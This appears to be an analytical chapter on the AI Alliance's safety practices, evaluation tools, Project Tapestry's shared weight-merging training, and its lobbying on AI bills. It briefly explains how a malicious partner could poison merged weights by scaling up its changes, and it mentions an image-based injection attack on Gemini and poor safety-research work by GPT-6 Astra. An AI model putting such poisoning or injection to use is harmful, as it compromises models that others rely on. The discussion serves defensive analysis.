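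Membership in the AI Alliance does not seem to bind anyone to a particular safety practice. Suppose the company behind Heron, the invented hacking model, were a member. It could publish the weights on its own website without asking anyone. If it wanted Alliance support for Heron, a board or its delegates would have to approve the project. They could refuse support or withdraw it later, but they could not stop the release.

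The rules also forbid sharing confidential information in any Alliance project, discussion or event. This keeps the work open and helps competing companies comply with antitrust law. But it makes the Alliance a poor place to report a flaw that attackers could exploit before a fix exists. A member who found one would have to contact the affected developers privately, outside the Alliance, or tell everyone at once.

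### The working group and its survey

The Alliance began its safety work with a trust and safety working group. The AI Alliance's *Trust & Safety Working Group* lists Joe Spisak of Meta and Dean Wampler of IBM as the group's leaders and schedules a half-hour meeting every two weeks. That is enough time to present a tool or a paper, but members had to do any testing outside the meetings. By the end of 2024, the group had more than 230 participants from over 40 organisations. One of its first products was a guide to existing tools, including Meta's Llama Guard and IBM's Granite Guardian.

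Spisak, Greco and colleagues surveyed member organisations about their safety practices in 2024 and received 110 responses. On average, respondents rated the importance of safety for their applications at about 8 out of 10. Their main motive was legal concerns, followed by regulation and customer satisfaction. They mostly deployed chatbots, coding assistants and tools that summarise text. Llama and OpenAI's closed GPT models were the two most popular model families, even though the respondents belonged to an alliance for open AI.

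The top gap respondents identified was a lack of trust in current benchmarks. They most wanted better safety evaluations, followed by automatic red teaming and better guardrails, such as guard models. If the organisations that rely on safety benchmarks don't trust them, a good published score is weak evidence that a model, open or closed, is safe.

Two thirds of respondents had not seen a use of AI that was too risky to deploy, which Spisak and colleagues say runs "counter to many narratives". This finding has little bearing on the most serious fears about open weights, because a company that builds a tool for summarising contracts has no reason to find out whether the underlying model could help someone make a weapon. The survey also doesn't represent the Alliance as a whole, since about half of the respondents worked for large companies, which made up only 19% of the membership.

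When asked what the survey had left out, respondents mentioned autonomous agents and the trustworthiness of data and supply chains. Spisak and colleagues acknowledge that while companies kept releasing open language models, safety had been "less of a focus".

### Tools for evaluating models

The Alliance's main response to the distrust of benchmarks was the Trust and Safety Evaluations Initiative, which it launched in December 2024 and presented at the AI summit in Paris two months later. *Announcing the Trust and Safety Evaluations Initiative (TSEI)* says the ultimate goal is to let developers with little experience find and use the tests they need. The AI Alliance's *Trust and Safety Evaluations Initiative* (2025) describes four parts. For a company that wants to build a chat assistant for clinics, they would work like this:

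1. **Taxonomy.** The company looks up healthcare in an organised list of concerns. The list combines earlier ones by IBM, Meta and MLCommons, and covers performance as well as safety. It might tell the company to check for wrong dosages and leaks of patients' data.
2. **Evaluators.** For each concern, the company finds a program that tests for it. If there isn't one, the gap is visible and somebody can write one.
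3. **Leaderboards.** The company compares how popular open models score on those tests, chooses a model and downloads the tests in a form that is ready to run.
4. **Reference stack.** This set of software runs the tests on the company's own fine-tuned version, first during development and then while clinics are using the assistant.

In December 2024, the Alliance released the start of the taxonomy, version 0.1 of the reference stack, and a dashboard called Safety BAT. The dashboard compares benchmarks so that a developer can cover the most concerns with the fewest tests.

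One common way to compare two benchmarks is to see whether they rank models in the same order. With five models there are ten possible pairs. If the benchmarks agree about which model is safer in nine pairs and disagree in one, their agreement, on a measure called Kendall's tau, is:

(9 − 1) / 10 = 0.8

A developer might then decide to run only one of the two benchmarks. But high agreement does not show that either benchmark is right. Two tests that use only English questions may rank models almost identically and both miss a flaw that appears in Swahili. This kind of dashboard can save work, but it does not address the members' complaint that they don't trust the benchmarks.

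The Alliance planned to turn these pieces into an industry-standard hub during 2025, with new benchmarks for fields such as health, finance and education. In 2026, it still listed the reference stack, a project called "Evaluation is for everyone", and a newer project that teaches companies how to test AI applications. It is unclear how much of the taxonomy now has working tests.

There seem to be no public figures on how many developers have used the initiative's tools. Some components are popular. Spisak and colleagues note that one of them, EleutherAI's lm-evaluation-harness, had appeared in hundreds of papers, but its popularity came from earlier work outside the initiative.

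The initiative is best at helping downstream developers find known kinds of flaws before they launch a product. That could prevent much ordinary harm, such as bad advice from the clinics' assistant. A taxonomy is less helpful for finding dangers that nobody has thought to list.

### Training a shared model without moving data

Project Tapestry, which the Alliance launched in 2026, is its largest attempt at open development. The AI Alliance announced it together with the appointment of Yann LeCun, who had left Meta to start his own company, as chief science adviser. The aim is for organisations in different countries to train a powerful model together while each keeps control of its own data. *Project Tapestry · Workshop Report*, the Alliance's account of a planning meeting in Paris in May, describes the process:

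1. Each partner receives a copy of the same base model.
2. It trains the copy on its own machines with its own data.
3. It sends back the changes in the weights, but not the data.
4. The consortium reviews the changes and merges those it accepts into a new base model.
5. The partners receive the new base model, and the cycle starts again. Each can also adapt the model to its own language, laws or industry and keep that version.

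In the simplest kind of merging, each partner's change counts in proportion to an agreed share:

new weight = old weight + (share₁ × change₁) + (share₂ × change₂) + …

Suppose one weight starts at 0.50. Training in India raises it to 0.56, and training in Australia raises it to 0.52. If each partner has a half share, the merged weight is 0.50 + 0.03 + 0.01, or 0.54. The consortium repeats this for every weight.

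Wampler told the workshop that averaging alone is not enough. He wants a record of every contribution, maintainers who review changes as they do in open-source software, and a way to undo any single change. These safeguards matter because a partner could submit harmful changes, as Jia Tan did with XZ Utils. Reviewers cannot read changes to weights as they read code, so they would have to test a model that includes the changes. Averaging the weights of four partners cuts a malicious partner's change to a quarter of its size, but that partner can make the change four times as large unless reviewers limit its size. Undoing the change later may not remove all its effects, because the other partners will have continued training from the merged model.

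Keeping data private also limits what outsiders can check. David Thiel could search LAION-5B for abuse images because its list of images was public. Tapestry asks partners to describe the source, licence and privacy status of their data, but the most sensitive data stays on their own machines. This lets more organisations help build the model, but outsiders may be able to inspect less of its training data than they can with Olmo 3 or Apertus.

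Two of Tapestry's eight provisional work groups deal most directly with these problems. According to the *Project Tapestry* technical website, the evaluation certification group will decide what evidence partners must produce before anyone accepts a claim that a model is capable, safe or culturally aligned. This requirement could become the closest thing the Alliance has to a binding safety rule. But it applies to claims, so it may not stop a partner from releasing a model without claiming it is safe.

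The security and privacy group will study whether the changes in weights can reveal private data, and how to preserve a model's safeguards during training. One method on its list is secure aggregation, which lets the consortium see the sum of all the changes but not what each partner sent. This protects the partners' data but makes it harder to review or undo any one partner's contribution.

The Alliance reported Tapestry's first results on 1 September 2026. BharatGen, a publicly funded Indian AI programme, and Monash University in Australia took part in experiments at four sites in India, Australia and the United States. In *Project Tapestry*, the Alliance says the sites trained and tuned shared models by exchanging only weights.

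In the experiments, halving the number of times the sites merged their changes made the result about a third worse for the same total amount of training. The Indian site had more computing power and a better network connection, so it finished its data first and took in only a couple of updates from the Australian site. The same imbalance could delay a correction from a slower partner. But sites that lost contact with a partner could keep training with the latest update they had.

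### A failed experiment in public

The Alliance also published an unsuccessful experiment, in which its researchers tried to bring a model closer to a particular culture's values by training it further on text from that culture. The model's answers to surveys about values changed, but its behaviour in open-ended use did not change significantly. For example, such a model might start to agree in a survey that adults should care for elderly parents at home, but give a user with a frail mother the same advice as before.

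A contributor named Jesse wrote a program for the project that shows how to separate the effect of culture from that of language. It compares an unchanged model with one trained on ordinary text in the relevant language and one trained on culturally specific text. Each model answers questions from the World Values Survey, an international poll. The program places the answers on a chart with two scales, one from traditional to secular values and the other from concern with survival to self-expression. If the culturally trained model moves further than the one trained on ordinary text, language alone cannot explain the difference. The published result probably came from a later version of this program and a separate test of open-ended behaviour.

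The finding was partly foreseeable, because *Fluent but Foreign* (2025) had tested models on both values and everyday practices and found that even models made for a particular region lacked cultural alignment. Still, the Alliance published its result before anyone had trained a large Tapestry model, so partners can try another method with little wasted work. Advocates of open development want this kind of early disclosure.

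The failure also matters for safety testing, because a model that learns to answer a questionnaire correctly may not behave differently elsewhere. Developers who hope to improve safety with similar training should test the model in realistic conversations as well as on benchmarks.

The failure was easy to admit, though, because Tapestry had no customers to lose and no finished product to withdraw. OpenAI had more at stake when it reported GPT-6 Astra's poor work on safety research. Disclosing a serious flaw in a model that its partners had already released would be a harder test for the Alliance.

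### Duties on developers or deployers

The AI Alliance has argued in several policy debates that responsibility should fall on whoever is best placed to reduce a particular risk, often the company that deploys a model. In its comments on NIST AI 800-1, the Alliance notes that using a model to summarise a local restaurant's lunch options carries little risk, while using it to summarise possible terrorist threats carries a lot. The company that trained the model cannot foresee every use, but the company that builds the application knows what it is for.

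This argument is strong when the harm is accidental, because a clinic can check an assistant's dosage advice better than the developer of a general-purpose model can. It is much weaker against deliberate misuse. A legal duty to use a model safely will not stop a criminal who downloads one to attack a hospital. The criminal is the deployer in that case, and only the developer could have acted before the release.

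The table shows how the Alliance applied its argument to three measures.

| Measure | Main duties it opposed | What it asked for | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047, 2024 | Being able to shut down a model and everything derived from it | Rules for high-risk applications, or duties limited to what a developer controls | The governor vetoed the bill |
| NIST AI 800-1, 2024 | Monitoring use and withdrawing access after release | Guidance for everyone involved in building and using AI | A second draft covered more of them |
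| New York's RAISE Act, 2025 | Assessing and reducing the risk of misuse by others, and publishing safety plans | That the bill not move forward | The governor signed a rewritten, weaker version |

The AI Alliance objected to the shutdown requirement in California's SB 1047 because a developer cannot shut down copies of a model on other people's machines. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, met much of this objection by limiting the requirement to models under the developer's control. The Alliance also opposed a test for exempting less dangerous models. A model would fail if outside experts could give it a hazardous ability through fine-tuning, which the Alliance considered a nearly impossible standard. In a later letter, the Alliance said it supported thoughtful regulation but asked for a veto of the bill. OpenAI's later worst-case tests of gpt-oss suggest that a developer can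 at least estimate the danger from such fine-tuning, though not rule it out.

NIST AI 800-1 was voluntary draft guidance, and the Alliance accepted several of its aims. It agreed that developers of open models should do red teaming and suitable fine-tuning before release, and give downstream developers safety tools and instructions. But it considered monitoring and withdrawal incompatible with open models. It also admitted that misuse of these models is hard to track and that finding cases may require searching news reports and social media. Critics who warn about the loss of usage logs make the same point.

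The AI Alliance says NIST adopted many of its recommendations in the second draft, published in January 2025. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) confirms that this version had more guidance for other parts of the supply chain. The Center also saw some of its own comments reflected in the draft, so it's hard to say how much influence the Alliance had.

In a June 2025 letter to New York's legislative leaders, the AI Alliance (2025) called the RAISE Act a likely "de facto ban" on releasing large open models in the state. It argued that developers would be liable for harm they could not prevent, and that start-ups would lose access to free models if developers stopped releasing them. The Alliance also rejected the bill's use of computing power as a measure of danger, because smaller and more efficient models keep catching up with larger ones.

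The bill applied to a fairly small group of developers. According to the Alliance's campaign page, *Don’t let the RAISE Act drive New York’s innovators, researchers, and businesses*, it covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing to train. It also covered models distilled from them, meaning trained on a larger model's answers, if the distillation cost more than $5 million. The harms it addressed were deaths or serious injuries to at least 100 people, or a billion dollars of damage. The fine for a first violation could reach $10 million, a tenth of the minimum training cost for the larger models.

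Supporters saw the bill mainly as a demand that powerful companies be more open. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* describes the proposal, by Assembly Member Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes, as "primarily a transparency bill" that would require safety testing and incident reports. More than 150 parents asked Governor Kathy Hochul to sign it unchanged. Neither the case for transparency nor the parents' support fully resolves the Alliance's complaint that the standard for an "unreasonable risk" was too vague. But the Alliance's position was also awkward, because it defends open models as more transparent while dismissing the bill's disclosure rules as bureaucracy.

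The law that Hochul signed in December 2025 still requires developers of large models to describe their safety plans and report major incidents to the state's attorney general. *New York’s landmark AI safety bill was defanged* reports that the rewritten bill was much more favourable to technology companies, and that the Alliance had run an advertising campaign against the bill. Universities were part of that push through their membership, so a university that joins the Alliance to work on research can become associated with a campaign about legislation.

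### Risks that the Alliance's work has revealed

The Alliance's projects do not seem to have publicly reported a serious danger in a released model that others had missed. The cultural tuning result is probably the clearest problem its own work has revealed so far.

Individual members have found more. Meta used its CyberSecEval tests to find cybersecurity weaknesses in several open and closed models. Members of the working group also recommended existing research on an attack that used images to inject code into Gemini Advanced, a closed Google service. Spisak and colleagues helped publicise this work by including it in their survey report, but that does not show that the Alliance led to earlier discoveries. IBM researchers published AttaQ, a set of questions designed to provoke harmful answers, shortly before the Alliance was formed.

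This record may leave out flaws that companies found with the reference stack and quietly fixed before launch. The Alliance could gauge its effect better by asking users of its tools to report, even anonymously, how many flaws they found and at what stage.

Safety has also become less prominent in the Alliance's work. In its 2024 review, the Alliance discussed safety first, and the evaluations initiative was one of two major new programmes. On its 2026 list of projects, safety and governance come third, after AI agents and after open data and models. Its summary of a July 2026 webinar about future plans covers fundraising, policy and Tapestry but not safety evaluation. Several of the Alliance's autumn articles are about Tapestry and national control of AI.

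The order of topics on a website is weak evidence of how much money or time they receive, and Tapestry includes some safety work. But the three areas Tapestry chose for September to November 2026 are shared training, cultural alignment and data governance, and none is primarily about dangerous abilities or misuse.

### IBM and Meta after the launch

The Alliance's two founders disclose very different amounts about their models. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford and other universities, gives companies one point for each of 100 kinds of information they disclose. These include the sources of their training data, the computing power they used, their safety tests and how people use their models. The December 2025 edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies.

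IBM scored 95, the highest result since the index began in 2023. It met six criteria that no other company met. Meta scored 31, down from 60 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline*. The researchers had made the criteria stricter, which explains part of the drop, but IBM's score rose under the same criteria. The researchers assessed both companies on open-weight models, IBM's Granite 3.3 and Meta's Llama 4.

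Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that developers of open-weight models scored higher overall than closed developers. The five open developers averaged about 50 points and the eight closed ones about 35, but without IBM the open average falls to about 39. Whether a company publishes weights or belongs to the Alliance is therefore a poor guide to how much else it discloses.

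The index measures disclosure, not safety, so IBM's models could still be more dangerous than their score suggests. But outsiders can check IBM's claims more easily. The Alliance had cited the index in its comments to NIST as one way to provide transparency about open models.

Meta's formal role in the Alliance has shrunk. In June 2025, the Alliance said a Meta representative would co-chair both boards with Anthony Annunziata of IBM. In April 2026, its *Leadership* page still listed Meta's seats as "To be announced", and by August the Alliance had removed them. The association still names Meta as a member, and in July Meta signed Nvidia's open letter defending open weights. The Alliance does not appear to have explained the change. *It's everyone but Meta in a new AI standards group* (2025) reported in December 2025 that Meta planned to make its best models proprietary, which could be a reason.

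Annunziata was also missing from the list by late November 2026. According to the AI Alliance, the charity's board then consisted of LeCun and representatives of Aitomatic, MLCommons, Common Crawl and BrightQuery. The page listed no board members for the trade association. IBM is still involved in the Alliance's daily work through Agata Ferretti of IBM Research, who leads its European activities.
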